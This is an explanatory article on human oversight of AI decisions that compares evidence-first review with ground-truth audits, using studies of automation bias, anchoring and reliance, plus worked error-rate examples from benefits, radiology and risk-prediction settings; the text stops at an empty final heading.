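# Evidence-First Review and Ground-Truth Audits in Human Oversight of AI Decisions

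## The overseer's task and the two methods

Human oversight of AI decisions means having people catch and correct the errors of AI systems that make or recommend decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, grant a visa or treat a patient. The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for this task, and the reviewer is the person who examines individual cases on the overseer's behalf. Reviewers often accept wrong recommendations, and researchers and institutions have proposed two remedies. In evidence-first review, the reviewer studies the case and commits to a judgement before seeing what the AI recommends. In a ground-truth audit, the overseer checks a sample of AI decisions against what was true in each case.

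Suppose a benefits officer is reviewing a claim for food assistance. The screen shows the system's recommendation, "refuse, 92% confidence", and a link to the claimant's file, which holds payslips, a tenancy agreement and a letter from an employer. The officer can open the file, work out the household's income and compare it with the legal limit. The officer can also read the recommendation, find nothing odd in it and press "confirm" without checking the evidence. The office will log both as a human review that agreed with the system. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags possible problems in food-assistance cases.

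Something close to the second case seems to have happened at Cigna, a large US health insurer. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. Cigna refused one $350 bill for a vitamin D test, then paid it after an outside doctor read the patient's record and judged the test medically necessary. Cigna called the description of its process incorrect. The dispute is still in court. When the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, they were still questioning witnesses, and the trial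 date was 30 November 2027.

Office rules, as well as haste, can make acceptance the easier choice. For example, UK Home Office staff use IPIC, a tool that recommends immigration cases for action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that staff must explain a rejection in writing but not an acceptance. The Home Office, quoted by the ICO (the UK's information regulator), says that staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, which can be true even if rejection requires more work. In Poland, job centres began in 2014 to use a score to sort unemployed people into three categories, and clerks were free to treat the score as advice. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks nevertheless treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the score as one part of a wider assessment.

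### Automation bias, anchoring and their results

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking. The term is older than modern AI and comes largely from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. An officer who refuses a valid claim because the screen recommends refusal makes an error of commission. An officer who pays an invalid claim because the system raised no flag makes an error of omission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people feel. It can be large even among specialists. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%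 when the suggestion was wrong.

Anchoring is the pull of the first opinion or number seen on later judgement. It overlaps with automation bias, but an officer can read every page of the file and still suffer from it. Suppose the officer would have put the household's monthly income at $2,000, the AI's figure is $2,600, and the officer settles on $2,300. Psychologists express the pull as the weight of advice:

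weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Here it is 300 ÷ 600, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it fully.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both tendencies in the same people. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Some of the 7% is probably ordinary inconsistency between two readings,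 since the experts never repeated the task without the AI. The AI's influence is not necessarily a mistake either, because moving halfway towards good independent advice is sensible. Overall, the AI improved the experts' accuracy.

Automation bias and anchoring are tendencies in the reviewer. The overseer cares about their result, overreliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. The opposite mistake, a false override, means replacing a correct recommendation with a wrong judgement. It gets less attention and may be just as common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the US Military Academy and members of the general public both discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious could therefore reduce overreliance but leave the total number of errors unchanged or higher.

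### What agreement hides

To tell good reliance from bad, the overseer has to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme with four outcomes for cases where the reviewer's first judgement and the AI's recommendation differ and one of them is right.

| First judgement | AI recommendation | What the reviewer does | Outcome |
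|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it to match the AI | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it to match the AI | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the judgement | Incorrect self-reliance (a false override) |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the top two rows in which the reviewer kept their own answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the bottom two rows in which the reviewer switched to the AI's answer. An ideal reviewer scores 1 on both. A reviewer who always adopts the AI's answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance.

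The table deliberately omits cases in which the first judgement and the recommendation agree. If the officer had already concluded "refuse" from the payslips, a final refusal doesn't show whether the AI had any influence. Studies treat these cases differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about half used an older scheme, which counts every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as overreliance, even when the reviewer had made the same mistake unaided. This is also the broad sense of "overreliance" given above. The second row of the table covers only the overreliance that can be attributed to the AI.

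Agreement rates are even less informative when nobody recorded a first judgement. For example, two officers might each decide 1,000 claims with an AI that is wrong on 100 of them. The first overrides exactly those 100 and gets every claim right. The second accepts all 100 errors, overrides 100 correct recommendations, and gets 800 right. Both agreed with the AI 90% of the time, so an overseer who watches only the agreement rate will think them equally careful.

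Researchers have mostly solved this problem by asking participants for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats this prior prediction as necessary for measuring reliance, since without it there is no baseline. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided, saw the advice and then decided again. They were therefore already working under something like evidence-first review, and their rates of overreliance may understate those in AI-first review. In AI-first review, the more usual workflow, the reviewer can see the recommendation before or while examining the case.

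### How evidence-first review works

Some studies call the method "AI-second" or "two-step". It is one of several designs known as cognitive forcing, which make the reviewer think before accepting a recommendation. Another such design is a compulsory delay. In the benefits office, the two-step method would work as follows.

1. The officer opens the raw case materials: the payslips, the tenancy agreement and the employer's letter. A summary or score that the AI made from them does not count, because any mistake in it would reach the officer before the recommendation did.
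2. The officer records a judgement, "grant" or "refuse", and how confident it is. The software locks the entry.
3. The software reveals the AI's recommendation.
4. The officer keeps the judgement or revises it. The software stores both versions.
5. Where the officer and the AI still disagree, the case goes to a second reviewer or a supervisor.

The method works on individual cases, before the claimant gets a letter. The errors it can catch depend on the reviewer's unaided accuracy, which is how often the reviewer is right without seeing any AI output. Suppose the officer is right on 85% of claims and the AI on 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 claims, the AI will be wrong on 100. The officer's first judgement will be right on 85 of those, which will show up as disagreements. On the other 15, both are wrong in the same way, so no disagreement appears. On another 135 claims,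 the AI will be right and the officer wrong. The office then has 220 disagreements to settle, and the AI is right in most of them. An officer who always stood by the first judgement would be right on 85% of claims, worse than the AI alone. Much of the method's value therefore depends on steps 4 and 5, because a workflow that stops at step 3 only produces a list of disagreements.

The figure of 15 in 1,000 optimistically assumes that the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If a forged employer's letter or an unusual form of income misleads both, they will agree on a wrong answer more often than that. The method also cannot catch errors in cases that never reach a reviewer. If officers see only the claims that the AI proposes to refuse, they will not find the ones it wrongly approved.

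### How a ground-truth audit works

An audit starts from the other end, with decisions that the AI has already made.

1. The overseer draws a sample of the AI's decisions, preferably at random, including cases that nobody complained about.
2. For each sampled case, someone establishes the verified outcome: what was true, determined independently of the AI and of the reviewer who handled the case. In the benefits office this could mean fresh income records from employers and a new calculation by an officer who has not seen the earlier result.
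3. The overseer compares the verified outcome with the AI's recommendation and also with the final human decision.
4. From the comparison the overseer estimates how often each is wrong, and for which kinds of case.
5. The overseer acts on the result, by correcting the software, changing the review procedure, suspending the tool or reopening past decisions.

Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for the random sample. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a refusal from its system, so an insurer that counted successful appeals would miss most of its wrong refusals.

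Independence in step 2 is hard to achieve, and a second opinion from another AI does not provide it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) tested their own software, in which AI agents search for experiments on human-AI collaboration and extract the results. They checked 30 papers by hand at each of three stages, and had an agent built on a different family of models check a larger random sample. The two sets of agents agreed closely, but the researchers warn that this does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors. They describe their own hand checks as a sanity check by people who were not independent.

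An audit can reveal failures that no single review would. Suppose an office samples 500 claims and finds the AI wrong on 50. The officers had corrected 20 of the 50, which gives an error detection rate (the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects) of 40%. They had also overturned 30 recommendations that were right. The final decisions were therefore wrong in 60 cases, or 12%, compared with 10% for the AI alone, so the review did net harm even if every officer acted in good faith. Repeating the audit every few months will also detect drift, a gradual change in the error rate as the claimants, the rules or the software change.

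A ground-truth audit usually comes too late for the people whose cases it examines. It yields an error rate, but claimants outside the sample whom the system wrongly refused stay refused unless the office reopens their cases. A small sample can also miss a rare but serious error. In some fields the correct answer never becomes known. A bank, for example, cannot observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. The overseer can partly get around the delay by slipping test cases with known answers, unannounced, into normal work. These test the reviewers as they work, but only on the kinds of case the overseer thought to plant.

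### Two standards of success

The law does not specify how well a reviewer with an AI should perform. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, and names neither evidence-first review nor ground-truth audits. The standards in use come from research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish synergy, in which the person with the AI does better than either would alone, from augmentation, in which they do better than the person alone. For an overseer, the demanding part of synergy is doing better than the AI alone, because a reviewer who cannot do that is making the decisions less accurate. Augmentation is the more lenient standard, and in its minimal form it requires only that the AI not make the reviewer less accurate than they would be without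 it. It is the natural standard where law or ethics rules out full automation.

The same workflow can pass one test and fail the other. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone reached 73%. On images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. The researchers guess that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

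The hotel-review result is closer to the norm. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. Their 2026 analysis of 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons were used to estimate the shortfall, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself, and results varied greatly between experiments.

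Both standards are averages, and an average can stay the same even when the errors fall on different people. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) therefore sorts results by what the decision-maker would have concluded without the AI. One group is patients whose cancer a clinician would have found unaided but missed with the AI's help. Another is patients whose cancer was found only because of the AI. A hospital with equal numbers in the two groups would just meet the lenient standard. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts patients in the first group as harmed by the system, regardless of the average. It reports that, in data from two experiments with human participants, designs that caused less of this harm also lost some accuracy.

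## Why the order of evidence and recommendation should matter

The case for evidence-first review rests on independence. If the benefits officer works out a household's income before seeing the software's answer, the two can make mistakes independently. When both conclude "refuse", the overseer has some reason to believe it. When they disagree on whether to grant or refuse, one of them is mistaken, and the overseer knows to recheck that file. Agreement is much weaker evidence in AI-first review. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) supports the general argument with simulations in which people whose estimates converged tended to be more accurate, provided that the estimates were independent and unbiased.

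### Advice before and after a first judgement

Psychologists have tested the effect of this order with human advisers. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked 120 Canadian students to date 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company. One group acted as advisers. A second group gave their own dates and then saw an adviser's, and a third saw the adviser's date first. The median gap between a student's date and the adviser's was 50 years in the group that answered first and 10 years in the group that saw the adviser's date first.

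That alone could be a sensible use of advice, but the advice-first group was also more confident in the adviser's date. Every student then judged the chance that the true date lay within a band around the adviser's. Both groups had the same information by this point, yet the advice-first group put the chance at 53% on average and the judge-first group at 48%. (The true figure was 18.5%.) Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. In their account, the adviser's number shifts what people take to be their own opinion, and people then treat the resemblance as evidence that the adviser is right. In a later experiment, Koehler and Beauregard told students who had seen the advice to give the date they would have given without it. Those dates were still typically 20 years from the adviser's, compared with 55 for students who had not seen it. If reviewers are similar, telling them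 to form their own view while the recommendation is on the screen will not restore independence.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) also found that order matters when people guess ages from photographs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, one experiment gave some of its 1,232 participants deliberately bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old was 20 or 60. People who saw the advice first stayed too close to the bad numbers. When the advice was good, they moved away from it, apparently because they treated it as a starting point that needed adjusting. People who made their own guess first were more accurate, although either order was better than no advice. In a separate survey of 605 people, those who saw the advice first had less confidence in it, the opposite of what Koehler and Beauregard found. The two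 studies used different tasks and different advice (one student's guess in one, the median of many guesses in the other), and it isn't clear which result would carry over to AI.

Judging first can also lead people to give advice too little weight. Rader and colleagues' participants tended to ignore advice that was far from their first guess. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets, with 17,296 people, in which participants gave an estimate, saw advice and could then revise. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as poor, 37% when neutral and 48% when good. Moving halfway is about right for an adviser as good as oneself, so people gave too little weight to better ones. Yaniv (2012) suggests that people with no opinion of their own attend to all the available opinions and look for the middle. An officer who has already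 entered "grant" may instead defend that decision.

Researchers also disagree about whether "anchoring" is the right word for following an AI. In the classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a rigged wheel stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 answered 25%, and those who saw 65 answered 45%. Unlike the wheel's number, an AI recommendation is usually relevant to the question. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that people who have good reason to think an AI is accurate are behaving reasonably when they follow it, even when it turns out to be wrong. This is largely right, but it doesn't explain Koehler and Beauregard's confidence result, since both groups in that study had the same information.

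### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 yes/no cases and the reviewer, independently, is right 85% of the time. They agree on about 815 cases, and only 7 or 8 of those shared answers are wrong. They disagree on about 185, and the AI is wrong in about 42 of these. Disagreement works well as a filter because it puts 85% of the AI's errors in less than a fifth of the cases.

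The AI is still right in 77% of the disagreements, so a reviewer who knows this will usually yield and leave the AI's errors uncorrected. Always yielding results in 50 wrong decisions, the same number as with no reviewer, while never yielding results in 150. Getting better at spotting the AI's errors does not remove the problem. Even a reviewer who was right on all 50 of the AI's mistakes, and wrong on 150 other cases, would face 200 disagreements in which the AI was right 75% of the time.

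The first judgement is therefore valuable only if someone brings more information to the disagreement. One option is another person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. If *h* is the accuracy of each person and *m* that of the AI, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the whole procedure is

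*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. With *h* = 0.85 and *m* = 0.95, the result is 96.5%, which means about 35 errors instead of 50 but requires 185 extra reviews. The advantage disappears when the AI's accuracy reaches about 97%, because two people who are each right 85% of the time are then no more likely to be right than the AI when they both disagree with it.

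The second reviewer should get the file without the earlier answers, which takes some discipline. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that thinking a decision through first makes people more likely to reveal their conclusion when they ask for advice, which undermines the adviser's independence.

Gathering more facts can work better than getting another opinion on the same documents. If the office phones the employer in each of the 185 cases and this settles 95% of them correctly, about 17 errors remain. Even perfect fact-finding would leave the 7 or 8 errors on which the reviewer and the AI agreed, since nobody would have a reason to phone the employer in those cases.

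The reviewer's confidence can also help if it tracks accuracy. Suppose the reviewer feels sure in 600 of the cases and is right in 588 of them (98%), but is right in only 262 of the other 400, so overall accuracy is still 85%. A reviewer who keeps their own answer when sure and accepts the AI's otherwise will make 12 errors in the first group and accept 20 AI errors in the second, for a total of 32, without any help from a colleague. The rule works because the reviewer's 98% accuracy when sure is higher than the AI's 95%. If the reviewer were right only 90% of the time when sure, the same rule would produce 80 errors.

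| How the office settles the disagreements | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The reviewer always keeps the first answer | 150 |
| The reviewer always yields to the AI | 50 |
| A second reviewer decides | 35 |
| The reviewer stands firm only when sure | 32 |
| New evidence settles 95% correctly | 17 |

The last three rows assume that errors are independent, which is as optimistic here as it was for the benefits claims. Suppose the reviewer is still right 85% of the time overall but catches only half of the AI's 50 errors. Then 25 errors pass because the reviewer agrees with the AI, and the AI is right in 83% of the 150 disagreements. If the second reviewer has the same weakness, the final count is about 54 errors, slightly more than the AI's 50 alone.

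Berger and colleagues found something like this when they recombined answers that people and AI systems had already given in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. In all six, their procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. In five of the datasets, people's decisions resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, so a second person added less than the formula assumes. An overseer who is free to automate might reasonably conclude that the reviewers should be removed, but one who has to keep a person in the process gets a better result from this procedure than from a majority vote of people.

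### Overreliance as a choice about effort

The independence argument depends on the reviewer making a judgement. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a rival account of overreliance that centres on whether people do this. It proposes that they accept an AI's answer when the effort of checking it seems to outweigh the benefit.

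They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze made no clear difference at either difficulty. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, presumably because following a line is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and didn't show this benefit. In another study, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

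The most striking result was that nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. Mazes are a favourable test for the theory because a wrong route has to cross a wall, which anyone who looks carefully can see, whereas a forged employer's letter has no such visible sign of error.

On this account, a conscientious officer might stop opening files. In the 1,000-case example, the officer would notice about 42 errors unaided, or one in every 24 files. If nobody rewards the officer for finding that error, the effort of opening the other 23 files is hard to justify.

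Vasconcelos and colleagues treat cognitive forcing as a change in the effort needed to check the AI. If they are right, a compulsory first judgement should reduce wrong acceptances, because an officer who has already added up the payslips can compare the total with the AI's with almost no further effort. But the software can only compel an entry, so an officer in a hurry can glance at the file, type "refuse" and then adopt whatever the AI recommends. The method should therefore help most where an honest first judgement is quick or a supervisor looks at first judgements, and least on long files with no reward for accuracy. It may even do worse than AI-first review with a good explanation. In the largest mazes, the AI's route made checking easy, and a reviewer who had to solve the maze before seeing the route would lose that help.

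Koehler and Beauregard cite earlier work in which neither rewards for accuracy nor warnings eliminated anchoring. If anchoring is the main cause of overreliance, even a well-paid and diligent reviewer needs to see the evidence before the recommendation. If lack of effort is the main cause, better pay or spot checks might achieve as much without changing the order. We guess that both play a part, in proportions that vary with the task.

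### How radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own

Even a diligent and independent first judgement can lose its value when the reviewer combines it with the AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this step. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They always saw the image, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was an academic image classifier from 2019 that had no access to the clinical history. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

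The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history did, shrinking the average gap between their estimates and the expert answer by 4%. The average for AI assistance included both gains and losses, as radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range.

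To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared what the radiologists did with the correct way of combining two pieces of evidence. They worked in log odds, a scale on which one adds evidence together:

final log odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log odds)

A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own has *b* = *d* = 1, where *b* is the weight on the AI's evidence and *d* is the weight on their own. The AI's evidence counts only so far as it adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias.

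Underweighting alone would still move the radiologists in the right direction, only too little. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same image they had read. Imagine a condition that 10% of patients have. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as new evidence will go higher than 50%. But the AI's prediction is probably based on the same shadow, so its lower figure may be a reason to go below 50%. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of readings, this kind of double counting moved radiologists in the opposite direction from correct updating, and that the AI made them less accurate in those readings.

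They therefore concluded that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI". They calculated the best policy for one condition, airspace opacity, at a cost of $10 per human reading. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost every case alone. If it costs much more, a radiologist should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction, but when it was uncertain, the radiologist did better without seeing the prediction.

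This supports the first half of evidence-first review, the unaided reading, but counts against the second half, in which the reviewer sees the recommendation and revises. A formula could instead combine the unaided reading with the recommendation. In these data, a statistical combination of the two was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. The researchers warn that people might change what they report if they knew a formula would adjust it. They also did not test having radiologists lock in a first answer and then immediately see the AI's prediction. Results varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help.

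### Predictions for the experiments

The anchoring and effort accounts both predict that evidence-first review will reduce agreement with wrong recommendations, though the effort account predicts this only when reviewers take their first judgement seriously.

Evidence-first review should also reduce agreement with right recommendations. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer initially disagrees with the AI in about 143 cases where the AI is right, and people are reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. A reviewer who stands firm in a fifth of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, will correct 8 or 9 errors and introduce 28 or 29. To break even, the reviewer has to stand firm more than three times as often when right as when wrong. Collins sees the same trade-off in an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who varied how long people had to think. The conditions that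 lowered agreement with wrong advice also lowered agreement with right advice, and overall accuracy barely changed.

The third prediction is that reviews will take longer, and how much longer depends on what reviewers did before. Officers who used to confirm recommendations from the summary screen will have to open every file. Radiologists already read the image, and in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment they were about 4% slower with the AI than without it, so requiring them to answer first might add little time. If this requirement adds no time in an office where people rarely opened the files, they are probably guessing, and the effort account predicts that they will accept as many wrong recommendations as before.

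## Online experiments that delay or hide the recommendation

Much of the current debate about evidence-first review goes back to an online experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It showed photographs of meals to 199 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested answers, and it was right on three-quarters of the questions. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little.

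Some workers had no AI, and some saw its recommendation and an explanation straight away. The others used one of three cognitive forcing designs. With "answer first", they answered alone and could revise after seeing the recommendation, as in evidence-first review. With "wait", the recommendation appeared after 30 seconds. With "show on request", it stayed hidden until they clicked a button. Workers answered 12 scored questions with each design they tried, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

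| Share of answers | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right removal and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right removal and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

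The forcing designs more than tripled the error detection rate for the first choice, from 8% to 27%. But workers with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so people still did worse on these questions with the forcing designs than without the AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve either. The averages in the table suggest that a small loss on the questions the AI got right, which were three times as common, cancelled most of the gain. On those questions, workers picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the recommendation at once and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. This five-point gap could be chance, but its direction is consistent with both the independence and effort accounts.

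Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three forcing designs, but only about 44 people tried each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People often cite it as evidence for having users answer before they see the recommendation, but it supports a 30-second wait about equally well.

### Who liked the designs and who benefited

Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 when the recommendation appeared at once. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, workers who liked and trusted the system less did better on the questions where the AI was wrong, so asking reviewers which screen they prefer may be a poor way to choose one. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist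 Giuseppe Riva speculates that, outside the experiment, professionals in medicine or law may put up with such friction, while users of consumer products will usually abandon a system that demands effort.

The researchers also divided the workers by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among workers above the median. Among those below it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The common claim that forcing mostly helps people who like to think is based on this result. The claim is weaker for the first choice alone, because the error detection rate rose by similar amounts in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the upper and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The upper half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half showed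 no such dislike. Overall accuracy did not clearly change in either half.

### Predicting before the risk score appears

Two years earlier, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) had reported a more favourable result for answering first. They asked 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would be rearrested or miss a court date. Another 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each worker judged 40 real cases with known outcomes. A statistical model also produced an estimate for each case. Some workers never saw it, some saw it from the start and some saw it only after making their own prediction.

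Green and Chen scored each prediction as

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who puts a borrower's risk at 20% scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults.

| Average score | No model | Model visible from the start | Predict first: before seeing the model | Predict first: after seeing the model | Model alone |
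|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Borrowers | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.823 |

In both tasks, workers scored best when they made their own prediction before seeing the model's, ahead of versions that added an explanation, filled in the model's estimate by default or told workers the outcome after each case. The margin was small, and the researchers calculated that it was about equal to the gain from making the model 1% better. The model alone still scored higher than every group of people who used it.

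The workers in the middle column had not yet seen the model's estimate for the case, but surprisingly, they did almost as well as people who had. Green and Chen attribute this to training, because seeing the model's estimates on earlier cases seems to have taught people how to judge the next one. That is good for accuracy but complicates the case for evidence-first review. If reviewers learn to predict as the model does, they may also learn its mistakes, and their first judgements will be less independent than they appear.

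The recommendations in this experiment can't be sorted into right and wrong, since a 30% risk estimate is not simply wrong when the defendant misses court. The nearest test is whether people relied on the model more when its estimate was closer to the outcome. People who predicted first did not, so their extra accuracy doesn't seem to come from spotting the model's errors.

Predicting first appeared to reduce one form of racial bias. When the model's estimate was higher than people's own, workers who saw it from the start moved about half the way towards it for black defendants but only 12% of the way for white ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. The gap was 7 points among workers who predicted first. The comparison is not exact, because Green and Chen measured movement from each worker's own first prediction in the group that predicted first and from other people's average prediction in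 the other group. A simpler measure showed the same pattern. On average, workers' departures from the model were harsher on black defendants than on white ones by 2.3 percentage points when they saw its estimate from the start and by 0.6 points when they predicted first.

### A good first judgement that did not last

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, separately examined people's judgements before and after they saw the AI's answer. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, which they then confirmed or changed. The other group confirmed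 or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgement when the assessment was no longer on the screen.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the judge-first group were right before they saw its assessment, but only 43% were right afterwards. In the AI-first group, 37% were right in their final judgement. The judge-first group's lead therefore shrank from 29 points to about 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

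Few people adopted the AI's answer outright. Of the 74 in the judge-first group, 10 agreed with it, 32 gave the right answer and the other 32 chose "medium", which counted as wrong. The false assessment mostly seems to have made people unsure. An overseer who counted only full agreement with wrong recommendations would have missed most of the errors.

In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the AI-first group got both right, compared with 35% of the judge-first group. But this compares people who had already seen correct advice with people who had not, so it measures how much the advice helped, not whether judging first made people reject it.

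The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements so that the right verdict would be obvious. Judging first again improved people's initial judgements. When the AI wrongly pointed to guilt, people who had not seen its assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had. The advantage disappeared once both groups had seen the AI's assessment, and only 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three of these cases right. The answer format may explain some of the drop, since people gave their own judgement on a 100-point scale but had to use the three categories when they changed the AI's assessment. In the six cases where the AI was right, the groups' own judgements did not clearly differ.

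Agudo and colleagues conclude that a third party should examine disagreements between the person and the AI. In their first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation were right about the case the AI got wrong, but some changed their answer after seeing it. A system that stored both answers could have sent all 49 cases to a third party, while one that stored only the final answer would have kept 32 correct answers.

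### When extra thought pays

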